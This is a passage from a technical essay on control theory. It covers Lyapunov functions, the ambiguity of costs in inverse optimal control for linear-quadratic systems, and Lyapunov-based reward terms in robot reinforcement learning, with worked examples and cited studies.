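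For some systems, no Lyapunov function passes this stricter test. Bárta proves that if a system spirals into its resting point and its linearization there has complex eigenvalues, then no twice-differentiable Lyapunov function has a metric that extends continuously to that point. If one did, the matrix of the linearized system would be a product of two symmetric matrices, one of them positive definite, and such a product has only real eigenvalues. The spiral from the last section, ẋ = −x − sy, ẏ = −y + sx, is an example for every nonzero s.

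A quasi-potential can describe the spiral because it doesn't have to account for all of the motion. With equal noise in every direction, it is (x² + y²)/2 for every s. The downhill part of the velocity is (−x, −y), and the rest, (−sy, sx), is motion around the origin that leaves the quasi-potential's value unchanged.

When a system does follow a gradient, choosing the noise can be equivalent to choosing the metric. If A is the inverse of the matrix that defines the metric, steepest descent has velocity b = −A∇V, which satisfies the quasi-potential equation. In our example, reducing the noise variance on the right to ⅕ and multiplying squared lengths there by 5 both give W.

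## A linear controller with quadratic costs

When the controller of a linear system minimizes a positive quadratic cost, the optimal cost-to-go is a Lyapunov function of the closed-loop system. We can therefore use one example to work out the ambiguity in both the cost and the Lyapunov function.

### A cart that a force brings to rest

A cart has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and a controller pushes it with a force u:

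ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u.

The controller minimizes the total of x₁² + x₂² + u² over all future time, without discounting. Suppose the lowest attainable total from each state is V = ax₁² + 2bx₁x₂ + cx₂². Under the best force, V falls exactly as fast as the controller pays, so the running cost plus the rate of change of V is zero. Under any other force this sum is positive. Written out, it is

x₁² + x₂² + u² + 2(ax₁ + bx₂)x₂ + 2(bx₁ + cx₂)u,

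which is lowest at u = −(bx₁ + cx₂). With this force, the sum is zero at every state only if

b² = 1, c² = 1 + 2b and a = bc.

Choosing b = −1 would make c² negative, so b = 1. Since V must be positive, c = √3 and a = √3. The optimal force and cost-to-go are therefore

u = −(x₁ + √3x₂) and V = √3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + √3x₂².

The controller's gain is (1, √3). It contains b and c but not a, which is why the cost is ambiguous.

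V is a Lyapunov function of the closed-loop system, but there are others. For example, x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate −2√3x₂². This rate is zero only when the cart is momentarily still, so the function also falls along every path. It can't be the cost-to-go for a quadratic state cost plus a multiple of u², because b would be zero and the optimal force would depend on velocity alone. For this controller, the cost-to-go must have b and c in the ratio 1 to √3, which convergence alone doesn't require.

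### A cost term that changes nothing

Now add 2s·x₁x₂ to the running cost, for some number s. Since ẋ₁ = x₂, this term is the rate of change of Φ = s·x₁², so adding it is potential shaping without discounting. The gain is still (1, √3), and the cost-to-go loses Φ and becomes

(√3 − s)x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + √3x₂².

The equations for b and c are the same as before, and only a has changed, to bc − s.

The state cost x₁² + 2s·x₁x₂ + x₂² is nonnegative at every state exactly when |s| ≤ 1. If we require this, the observer still has an interval of possible costs, up to overall scale.

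The new cost-to-go can still be a Lyapunov function outside this interval, because the controller also pays for its force. Along the controller's paths, the cost-to-go changes at the rate

−[2x₁² + 2(√3 + s)x₁x₂ + 4x₂²].

The cost-to-go's rate of change is negative away from rest if (√3 + s)² < 8. At equality, the rate is zero along one line, but paths cross that line immediately. The cost-to-go therefore falls strictly along every path for s from −√8 − √3 to √8 − √3 inclusive, or about −4.56 to 1.10. With s = −4, for example, the state (1, 1) has a cost of −6, but the force there adds (1 + √3)² ≈ 7.46, so the total cost is about 1.46 per unit of time.

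With a cost like that, we have to require the controller to bring the cart to rest. Otherwise it could let position, velocity and force all grow as eᵗ. The cost per unit of time would then be (3 − 8)e²ᵗ = −5e²ᵗ, and the total would fall without limit. When |s| ≤ 1, the cost is never negative, so the controller gains nothing by letting the cart run away.

### Which potentials avoid cross terms

Most potentials would give a cost outside the family we started with. The potential x₂² changes at the rate 2x₂u, and x₁x₂ changes at the rate x₂² + x₁u. Both rates contain a product of a state variable and the force, which the original cost doesn't have. The potential x₁² adds no such product because the force changes the position only through the velocity.

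For a general linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu, a quadratic potential has the form xᵀYx, where Y is a symmetric matrix. Its rate of change is 2xᵀYAx + 2xᵀYBu, so the cross terms between x and u vanish exactly when YB = 0. With n state variables and one force, we can choose coordinates in which the force acts directly on only the last variable. The last row and column of Y must then be zero, and the remaining entries form a symmetric matrix of size n − 1, which has n(n − 1)/2 free numbers. That gives one free number for the cart and three for a system with three state variables.

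If we allowed cross terms in the cost, knowing that a controller is optimal would tell us little about it. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with a fixed feedback gain is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. The same is true of sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal dynamics if the cost may also include derivatives of the force.

For the cart, shaping the original cost with V gives (u + x₁ + √3x₂)². The observed force makes this zero, the lowest possible value. The same construction works for any gain, good or bad. Subtracting the rate of change of another quadratic function W then makes W the cost-to-go, so even the ratio of b to c is no longer fixed.

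### Kalman's question

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Kalman asked whether a fixed gain that stabilizes a given linear system is optimal for some quadratic cost and, if so, for which ones. He considered costs with no cross terms and a nonnegative state cost.

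Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, recount that Kalman answered the question for a single force with a condition on frequencies. Suppose we disconnect the controller and push the system with a force that oscillates at frequency ω. The controller, if it were watching, would call for a force −L(iω) times the one we apply, where

L(iω) = K(iωI − A)⁻¹B

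and u = −Kx is the control law. For a controllable system, meaning one that the force can steer from any state to any other, a stabilizing gain is optimal exactly when |1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency.

The simplest example is ẋ = x + u, which runs away from 0 if left alone. With u = −kx it becomes ẋ = (1 − k)x, so every gain above 1 stabilizes it. Kalman's condition requires

(ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1) ≥ 1,

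which holds only for k ≥ 2. We can confirm this by solving for the cost. If the running cost is qx² + u² and the cost-to-go is px², the optimal gain is k = p, and q = k² − 2k. For k = 3, this gives the cost 3x² + u². For k = 1.5, it gives q = −0.75, so the controller would have to be rewarded for being away from its target. At k = 2, the cost is u² alone, and we again have to require the controller to bring the system to rest, because doing nothing would be free.

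An observer therefore learns less about the gain from stability than from optimality. The function x² falls for every gain above 1, so an observer who knows only that the system settles can't tell a gain of 1.5 from a gain of 3. Knowing that the controller also minimizes a nonnegative quadratic cost lets the observer rule out every gain below 2. If we set the weight on u² to 1, the gain also determines q, because the number of free parameters left in the state cost, n(n − 1)/2, is zero for one state variable.

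For the cart with a gain of (k₁, k₂), the squared size of 1 + L is

1 + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω² + k₁²/ω⁴.

Any two positive gains stabilize the cart, but Kalman's condition also requires k₂² ≥ 2k₁. With the gains (1, 1), which fail this condition, a cart released from rest overshoots its target by about 16% of its starting distance, whereas a cart that satisfies the condition never overshoots by more than e^(−π), or about 4%. Too little damping therefore shows that a controller isn't optimal for any cost of this kind.

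The two coefficients in this expression are the weights that the cost must put on x₂² and x₁². The number s doesn't appear, so Kalman's condition can show that a cost exists but can't determine which one. The state cost is nonnegative when |s| ≤ k₁√(k₂² − 2k₁). If k₂² = 2k₁, then s must be 0. This is the case for the gain (2, 2), whose cost must be a multiple of 4x₁² + u².

### When a deadline reveals the cost

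If the task ends at a time T, the shaping term 2s·x₁x₂ adds s·x₁(T)² − s·x₁(0)² to the total cost. The controller can influence the final position x₁(T), so to keep its behaviour the same we have to subtract s·x₁(T)² from the terminal cost. An observer who knows the terminal cost can therefore find s, but one who doesn't know it can't separate a change in the running cost from a change in the terminal cost.

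Li and colleagues prove the general version for controllable systems with a force cost of |u|². Let xᵀQx be the running state cost and xᵀFx the terminal cost. Two such pairs produce the same gain at every moment exactly when some constant symmetric matrix D satisfies BᵀD = 0, and the pairs differ by

ΔQ = −(AᵀD + DA) and ΔF = D.

This is shaping with the potential −xᵀDx. With m independent forces, D has (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free numbers. They find that the same differences describe the ambiguity when there is no deadline.

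The nonnegative state costs that fit the behaviour form a closed, bounded and convex set. The set is bounded because ΔQ always raises the cost of some states and lowers that of others, so adding a large enough multiple of it makes the cost of some state negative. If the true state cost is positive everywhere except at rest and there are fewer forces than state variables, infinitely many costs fit. If the true state cost is zero everywhere, no other cost fits. If it is zero at some states other than rest but not at all of them, whether other costs fit depends on the particular cost.

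They give examples of both outcomes for the system ẋ₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ + u, where the potential αx₁² adds α(4x₁² + 2x₁x₂) to the running cost.

- If the state cost is (2x₁ + x₂)², any nonzero α makes it negative somewhere, so this cost is the only one that fits.
- If the state cost is 2x₂², it stays nonnegative for α from 0 to 8, and Li and colleagues give this whole range as the answer.

Their problem also requires the terminal cost to be nonnegative, so the range in the second example is too wide. The terminal cost loses αx₁². If it starts as x₁² + x₂², as in their first example, it becomes (1 − α)x₁² + x₂², and α can't exceed 1. For the cart, if the true terminal cost is zero, the same requirement narrows the range of s from between −1 and 1 to between −1 and 0.

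In *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) prove that, in discrete time, the gains determine Q if the path has at least n + 2 time points. They assume a controllable system with an invertible matrix A, a force cost of |u|² and no terminal cost.

For a cart that moves in steps, with next position x₁ + x₂ and next velocity x₂ + u, that means four time points and three forces. The last force is zero because it affects only the final state, which has no cost. The second force affects the next velocity, and its gain determines the weights on x₂² and x₁x₂. For example, if the state cost is x₁² + 2s·x₁x₂ + x₂², the second force on a cart at rest at position 1 is −s/2. The first force also affects a later position, and its gain determines the weight on x₁². Zhang and colleagues also show that an estimate of Q from noisy recordings converges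 to the true Q as the number of recordings grows.

### When more than the state cost is missing

So far we have set the weight on the force to 1. With one force, this only fixes the units of cost, but with several, the observer may not know their relative weights. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, write the force cost as uᵀRu and ask when we can recover R on a finite horizon.

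If we know the running and terminal state costs, the gains determine R exactly when the rows of the gain matrix, as functions of time over the whole horizon, are linearly independent. Suppose a second motor moves only a part whose position and velocity do not enter the cost. The controller never runs that motor, so its row is zero and the weight on its force could be any positive number. When the rows are independent, an explicit formula gives R from integrals of the gain and the cost-to-go. A single moment is enough if the gain matrix has full rank at that moment. If we know only the terminal cost, the gain at the deadline determines R, provided that the terminal cost is positive away from rest and that no force has the same effect as a combination of the others.

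They also study the reverse problem, in which we know R. If the system is controllable, Q and F determine each other. This can fail if no force can affect some part of the state, because a cost on that part, like the bonus for sunny days that Rolland and colleagues described, doesn't affect any decision.

When both Q and F are unknown, they give a condition for the answer to be unique, which is that a certain matrix has full column rank. But Li and colleagues' count shows that at least one direction always remains free when there are fewer independent forces than state variables, so the matrix can't have full column rank in that case. The condition can hold only if the forces act directly on every state variable, as in ẋ = x + u. It never holds for the cart, where only the requirement that costs be nonnegative can rule out alternatives.

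An observer may not know the dynamics either. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, recover A and B from how the gain changes as a deadline approaches. For example, if ẋ = ax + bu, the gain is always 2 and the state decays at rate 1, then a − 2b = −1, which fits a = b = 1 but also a = 3 and b = 2. If the gain instead drops to zero at the deadline, the motion there gives a, and the earlier motion then gives b. The less the gain varies, the more the method amplifies errors in the data.

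Yu and colleagues aim to recover the true cost, not just one that reproduces the behaviour, so they assume that the terminal cost is a known multiple of the running state cost, and they fix the scale of R. The first assumption rules out shaping for the cart, because the term with s changes the x₁x₂ coefficient of the running cost and the x₁² coefficient of the terminal cost, so the two costs can't stay proportional. The observer would need an independent reason to believe the costs are proportional, since a cart with s = ½ and a suitably adjusted terminal cost would move the same way.

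Some methods look for any cost that reproduces the gain. In *Inverse reinforcement learning by expert imitation for the stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control*, Sun and Jia (2024) consider systems in which the random disturbances can grow with the state and the force. Their learner picks R freely and then adjusts Q until its optimal gain matches the expert's. They call the result an equivalent weight and point out that it may differ from the expert's own. The result can depend on where the learner starts. If it starts from the cart's cost with s = ½, its first gain already matches and it stops, even if the expert's cost has s = 0.

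### A second discount rate

Without a deadline, a change in how much the controller discounts the future can reveal s. Suppose the controller multiplies costs that lie t units of time ahead by e^(−ρt). Shaping with Φ now has to add the rate of change of Φ minus ρΦ. The term 2s·x₁x₂ is only the first part of this, so it amounts to proper shaping plus an extra cost of ρs·x₁². A controller with a positive s therefore acts as if it cared more about position. Solving the equations for a, b and c again with ρ = 0.5 gives different gains for costs that were indistinguishable before:

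| s | Gain without discounting | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 1.73) | (0.41, 1.12) |
| 0 | (1, 1.73) | (0.65, 1.29) |
| 1 | (1, 1.73) | (0.84, 1.40) |

Cao and colleagues, whose theorem on pairs of noisy agents we used earlier, prove a related result for systems with one state variable that moves in steps under random disturbances. The agent's action is normally distributed, with a mean that is linear in the state. The reward can be any quadratic function of state and action, including a cross term. If two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. Each policy restricts the three second-order coefficients to a line whose direction depends on the discount factor. The two lines aren't parallel, so they meet in at most one point. The same argument then works for the first-order coefficients.

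Any two discount factors are enough here, unlike in the general theorem, as long as the action affects the state. The cross term accounts for part of the ambiguity that the second agent removes. Without the cross term, one policy would usually fix the second-order coefficients, which agrees with the count of zero free potentials for a single state variable.

All of this requires the observer to know the discount rates. For ẋ = x + u, discounting at rate ρ lowers the smallest optimal gain from 2 to 2 − ρ. A gain of 1.6 isn't optimal for any nonnegative quadratic cost without discounting, but with ρ = 0.5 it is optimal for the cost 0.16x² + u².

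## A nonlinear controller: turning a Lyapunov function into a cost

For the cart, finding the best force meant solving three equations for three numbers. With nonlinear dynamics, the cost-to-go is an unknown function that must satisfy a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which Primbs (1999) describes as computationally intractable in general. Control engineers therefore often work backwards: they start from a function that some controller can make decrease, and look for a cost whose cost-to-go is that function.

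### Control Lyapunov functions

A control Lyapunov function is the counterpart of a Lyapunov function for a system whose controller we haven't chosen yet. It is zero at rest and positive elsewhere, and in every state away from rest, some available control makes it decrease. Once we fix a controller that always chooses such a control, it becomes an ordinary Lyapunov function for the closed-loop system.

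Let ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with a single control u. A function V then changes at the rate a + bu, where a = ∇V · f is the system's own contribution and b = ∇V · g is the influence of the control. Wherever b isn't zero, a large enough u of the right sign makes V decrease. The definition therefore restricts V only where b is zero, and a must be negative there.

For the cart, x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂u. This rate is zero whenever the cart is momentarily still, whatever the force, so the function isn't a control Lyapunov function, even though it fell along every path of the optimal closed-loop system. The cost-to-go √3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + √3x₂² is one, because it falls at the rate 4x₂² when x₁ = −√3x₂, which is where the force has no effect on its rate of change.

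In 1989, Eduardo Sontag gave an explicit formula that turns any control Lyapunov function into a stabilizing controller. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, present it in a form that for one control reads

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, with u = 0 where b = 0.

V then falls at the rate √(a² + b⁴). For ẋ = x + u and V = x², we have a = 2x² and b = 2x, so the formula gives u = −(1 + √5)x.

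### Working backwards to a cost

Suppose the running cost is q(x) + r(x)u², where the weight r is positive and may depend on the state. V is the cost-to-go if the lowest value of

q + ru² + a + bu

over all u is zero in every state. The lowest value occurs at u = −b/(2r), so we need q = b²/(4r) − a. We can therefore choose r first and calculate q from it, but q also has to be positive away from rest. Where b is zero, q equals −a, which is positive because V is a control Lyapunov function. Everywhere else, a small enough r makes q positive.

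Benachour, Stein Shiromoto and Andrieu (2018), in *Locally optimal controllers and globally inverse optimal controllers*, turn this idea into a proof for smooth functions that grow without bound. They cut the state space into layers between level curves of V and show that a small enough weight exists for each layer. If V matches the cost-to-go of some quadratic cost close to rest, the constructed cost can match that quadratic cost there. Primbs reports that Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović showed in 1995 that every control Lyapunov function is the cost-to-go for some "meaningful" cost, a property engineers call inverse optimality.

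For ẋ = x + u and V = x², the recipe gives q = x²/r − 2x², which is positive when r is less than ½. The controller is u = −x/r, so a constant r can produce any gain above 2, the same limit that Kalman's condition gave. Letting r vary with the state doesn't lower this limit, because it only multiplies the earlier state cost, (k² − 2k)x², by a positive r(x), which leaves its sign unchanged.

Krstić and Tsiotras (1999) generalize this doubling in *Inverse Optimal Stabilization of a Rigid Spacecraft*. If a controller of the form −b/r makes V fall, then multiplying it by any constant of at least 2 makes it optimal for a cost of this kind. This is useful in practice because, under mild conditions, they can design the controller to stabilize the system even when the motors deliver only half the commanded force.

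### What makes a cost meaningful

As with the cart, we have to restrict the cost, because any controller u = k(x) minimizes (u − k(x))². Krstić and Tsiotras call a cost meaningful if it puts positive penalties on both the state and the control. In *Inverse Optimal Cardano-Lyapunov Feedback for PDEs with Convection*, Belhadjoudja, Krstić and colleagues (2024) require only that the running cost be positive unless the state and control are both zero.

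More controllers are optimal for some cost that meets the weaker condition. One such cost is (u + x)² + ¼x². In the system ẋ = x + u, it equals (u + 1.5x)² minus the rate of change of x²/2, so the optimal gain is 1.5. We have just seen that no cost made up of a separate state penalty and a multiple of u² has this optimal gain.

Even a cost that passes the stricter test can look contrived, because the designer chooses V first and then calculates the cost from it. Krstić and Tsiotras acknowledge that their cost depends on the dynamics, and consider this reasonable if one wants an explicit solution. Their cost for turning a spacecraft contains the craft's moments of inertia, and it penalises torque less the further the craft is from its target. They regard the resulting stronger corrections as desirable, but they did not start with that cost in mind.

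Rodrigues, Henrion and Abedinpour Fallah (2018), in *An Inverse Optimality Method to Solve a Class of Optimal Control Problems*, give an example in which the origin of the cost is easy to see. The Van der Pol oscillator, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, obeys

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + ½(1 − x₁²)x₂ + u.

The controller u = −x₂ is optimal for the running cost x₁²x₂² + u², and the cost-to-go is V = x₁² + x₂². In the optimality equation, the term x₁²x₂² cancels the −x₁²x₂² that the oscillator's own friction contributes to the rate of change of V. This term is zero when the oscillator is displaced but momentarily still, which would be an odd thing for a designer to want. The controller just adds friction, and an engineer might choose it without any cost in mind. Proving that a controller minimizes some meaningful cost is therefore weak evidence about its designer's aims.

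### Putting a price on the remaining cost

So far we have held V fixed and looked for its cost. We can also start from a cost and its cost-to-go V, and see what happens when we replace V with φ(V), where φ(0) = 0 and φ has positive slope away from 0.

Let ℓ(x, u) be the running cost, without noise or discounting. For any control, the quantity

ℓ(x, u) + V̇

is zero if the control is optimal and otherwise at least zero. We can call it the waste, because the total cost of any path that comes to rest is V at the starting state plus the accumulated waste. Now multiply by φ′(V). Since φ′(V)V̇ is the rate of change of φ(V), this gives

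φ′(V)ℓ(x, u) + (rate of change of φ(V)) = φ′(V) · waste.

The right side is still never negative, and still zero for the original optimal control. So φ(V) is the cost-to-go for the running cost φ′(V)ℓ, and the same controller is optimal among those that bring the system to rest. In effect, φ′(V) weights any excess cost by a positive factor that depends on how much cost remains, so a controller with no excess cost stays optimal.

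Take ẋ = u with the cost x² + u². With V = x², the waste is x² + u² + 2xu = (x + u)², so the optimal controller is u = −x. If φ(V) = V², then φ′(V) = 2x², and the new running cost is

2x⁴ + 2x²u².

The waste becomes 2x²(x + u)², which is again zero when u = −x, and the cost-to-go is x⁴. From x = 2, the optimal path costs 4 under the first running cost and 16 under the second.

The freedom to replace a Lyapunov function with an increasing function of itself thus carries over to costs, as a rescaling that depends on the state. This rescaling isn't potential shaping, because a shaping term in this system has the form Φ′(x)u, which is linear in the control and so can't change the coefficient of u² from 1 to 2x².

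The rescaling also doesn't preserve the ranking of suboptimal controllers. Suppose controllers A and B both start from x = 2. Controller A pushes twice as hard as the optimal controller until x = 1, then behaves optimally. Controller B behaves optimally until x = 1, then pushes four times as hard as the optimal controller.

| Running cost | Optimal total | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
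| x² + u² | 4 | 4.75 | 5.125 |
| 2x⁴ + 2x²u² | 16 | 19.75 | 17.125 |

A is better under the first cost and B under the second, because the second penalizes waste far from rest more heavily. Shaping and positive scaling could not have reversed this ranking.

The two costs can also lead to different controllers when the environment changes. Add a second coordinate y with its own motor, so that ẋ = u₁ and ẏ = u₂, and let the cost be x² + y² + u₁² + u₂². The cost-to-go is x² + y², and multiplying the running cost by 2(x² + y²) leaves the optimal controller, (−x, −y), unchanged. Now double the second motor's strength, so that ẏ = 2u₂. The controller (−x, −y) is still optimal under the original cost, but not under the rescaled one. If it were, the new cost-to-go would have slope 4x(x² + y²) in x and 2y(x² + y²) in y. No function has both slopes, because the first changes with y at the rate 8xy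 and the second changes with x at the rate 4xy, and these rates would have to be equal.

If φ is bounded, running away from rest can cost less than returning to it. Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues train neural networks to solve an equation in which Zubov's rescaling, 1 − e^(−V), replaces V. This rescaling multiplies the running cost by φ′(V) = e^(−V), which is close to zero far from rest. In our example with ẋ = u, returning from x = 1 costs 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, but running away for ever with u = x costs only 1/e, about 0.37. If we used e^(−x²)(x² + u²) as the running cost, we would therefore have to require the controller to bring the state to rest.

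### A controller that needs only the order

This freedom has a practical use. Freeman and Primbs (1996), in *Control Lyapunov functions*, show that a method based on inverse optimality recovers the optimal controller whenever the level sets of V match those of the true cost-to-go. For the cost q(x) + u², the controller is a variation on Sontag's formula:

u = −(a + √(a² + qb²))/b.

Replacing V by φ(V) multiplies both a and b by φ′(V), and this factor cancels in the controller. For ẋ = x + u with q = x², V = x² and V = x⁴ both give the optimal controller, −(1 + √2)x. Sontag's own formula has b⁴ under the root, so the factor doesn't cancel. At x = 1, his formula gives −(1 + √5) with V = x² and −(1 + √17) with V = x⁴.

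If V ranks the states wrongly, the controller still stabilizes the system but can be far from optimal, as Primbs warns. For example, the true cost-to-go for the two equal motors is x² + y². If we use x² + 10y² instead, the controller moves at the right speed but in the wrong direction, reducing y much faster than x. From (1, 1), its total cost is about 2.71, compared with the optimal cost of 2.

### Where the rescaling fails

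When the controller discounts future costs at rate ρ, the minimum of ℓ + V̇ is ρV instead of zero. Multiplying by φ′(V) changes this minimum to ρVφ′(V), but it must equal ρφ(V) for φ(V) to be the new cost-to-go. The two are equal for every V only if φ is linear, so φ can only multiply V by a positive constant.

In the example with ẋ = u, let the discount rate be ρ = 1.5. The cost x² + u² now gives V = x²/2 and the controller u = −0.5x. Under the cost 2x⁴ + 2x²u², the optimal controller is about −0.69x, which is what the first cost would give with half the discount rate. Adding the state cost ρ(φ(V) − Vφ′(V)) restores the match, but the new running cost is no longer a rescaling of the old one.

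Noise also breaks the match. Let the noise have strength ε, as in the system with two valleys. The point never comes to rest, so we minimize the average cost per unit of time, and the equation gains the term ε times the second derivative of the cost-to-go. For V = x², this term is the constant 2ε, so the controller u = −x is still optimal, with average cost 2ε. For V = x⁴, the term is 12εx², which makes the left side of the equation vary with the state. It must be constant, so u = −x is not optimal for the rescaled cost. The amounts therefore matter when there is noise, as they do with gambles over paths.

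The rescaling can fail when time moves in discrete steps. Suppose an agent at A can go straight to its goal at a cost of 3, or go through B at a cost of 1 + 2.1 = 3.1. The direct route is best, and the remaining cost V is 3 at A and 2.1 at B. Multiplying each step's cost by 2V at its starting point changes the totals to 6 · 3 = 18 for the direct route and 6 · 1 + 4.2 · 2.1 = 14.82 for the route through B, which is now best. The order reverses because the direct step's whole cost is multiplied by the factor at A, even though the remaining cost falls from 3 to 0 during that step.

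### Adding a Lyapunov function to a robot's cost

Robots that learn by trial and error need less data when they plan over a shorter horizon, that is, with a smaller discount factor γ. But a short-sighted robot may fail to stabilize itself. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, address this by adding the change in an approximate control Lyapunov function W to the cost of each step:

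ℓ(x, u) + W(next state) − W(current state).

This resembles potential shaping, but W(next) lacks the factor γ that policy invariance requires. The added term equals proper shaping, γW(next) − W(current), plus an extra cost of (1 − γ)W(next). Westenbroek and colleagues derive this remainder in an appendix and note that the optimal policies are unchanged when γ = 1. For smaller γ, this is not guaranteed, as with the mismatch that Zhao and colleagues introduced for language agents.

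The method depends on this mismatch. Take a point that moves in steps, with next state x + u and cost x² + u². With γ = 0, the controller minimizes only the cost of the current step, so it chooses u = 0 and never moves. Proper shaping would add −W(x), which the control can't affect, and the point would still stay put. The term that Westenbroek and colleagues add does change the controller:

| W | Controller with γ = 0 |
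|---|---|
| x² | −0.5x |
| 1.618x² | −0.618x |
| 4x² | −0.8x |

All three controllers stabilize the point. The middle one is also optimal for the original cost without discounting, because 1.618x² is the undiscounted cost-to-go (to three decimals). With this W, the modified cost of a step equals its waste, so the same controller is optimal for every γ. The three functions rank the states identically but lead to different controllers, so the size of W matters here.

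Westenbroek and colleagues prove that if some control always reduces W by at least the running cost, the optimal controller stabilizes the system for every discount factor. They then tested the method with several robots:

- A four-legged robot learned to correct its walking speed from five minutes of real-world data with γ = 0. In simulation, the method needed about 2,000 steps to reach a tracking error that the standard cost first reached after about 24,000.
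- For a pole hinged to a moving cart, they used the value function from training in simulation as W. After 20 seconds of data from the real machine, the controller reliably swung the pole up and balanced it.
- In simulation, they doubled the mass of every link of a two-legged robot. The method learned to walk steadily within 40,000 steps, while the standard cost had not matched its tracking error after 1.2 million.

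The benefit depends on the quality of W. For a simulated pendulum with a strong motor, the method found a stabilizing controller in 5 iterations, compared with 92 for the standard cost. With a motor too weak to reduce W at every step, the method took 198 iterations, compared with 389 for the standard cost, and needed a larger discount factor. Tripling the mass and friction of the cart did not worsen the results, but the method failed when the length and mass of the pole were halved.

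Later work builds the Lyapunov function into the cost differently. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 2022 paper uses its method only to improve existing controllers and doesn't prove exponential convergence. They study the running cost

βV + κ · max(0, V̇ + λV),

where β and κ are positive weights. The first term charges for V itself, and the second for any failure to make V fall at the rate λV. This isn't shaping either.

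Their proof shows that the optimal cost-to-go J can't rise along a path, although discounted value functions sometimes can, as we saw at the start. Some controller makes V decay at rate λ or faster, so the second term of its running cost is always zero, and the controller's discounted total cost is at most βV/(ρ + λ). J can't be higher than that. The running cost is at least βV, and therefore at least (ρ + λ)J. Since J changes at the rate ρJ minus the running cost, it falls at least at the rate λJ.

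The guarantee weakens once the cost includes control effort, as it does in practice. Olkin and colleagues prove a discrete-time version for this case, but it requires a high enough discount factor. For example, suppose each step costs at least V, and the known stabilizing controller costs at most 2V per step, including effort, and shrinks V by 10% per step. The proof then holds only for discount factors above about 0.91.

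Olkin and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot to walk with these rewards, and its motion converged to the intended gait. But their theorems cover only controllers that are exactly optimal and bring a system to a single resting point. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet extended the analysis to walking cycles or to the way robots learn in practice.

The rewards also contain many terms besides the Lyapunov ones. In *Chasing Stability* (2025), which trains a humanoid to run, the term for V has a weight of 10, and the terms for the position and velocity of the supporting foot have weights of 4 and 2. Other terms penalize torque and abrupt actions. *MARCH* (2026), which trains humanoids to walk over sparse footholds, calculates V from a simplified linear model of the tracking error and acknowledges that V is unlikely to be a true control Lyapunov function for the robot. V guides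 training there, without a proof that some controller can always make it decrease.
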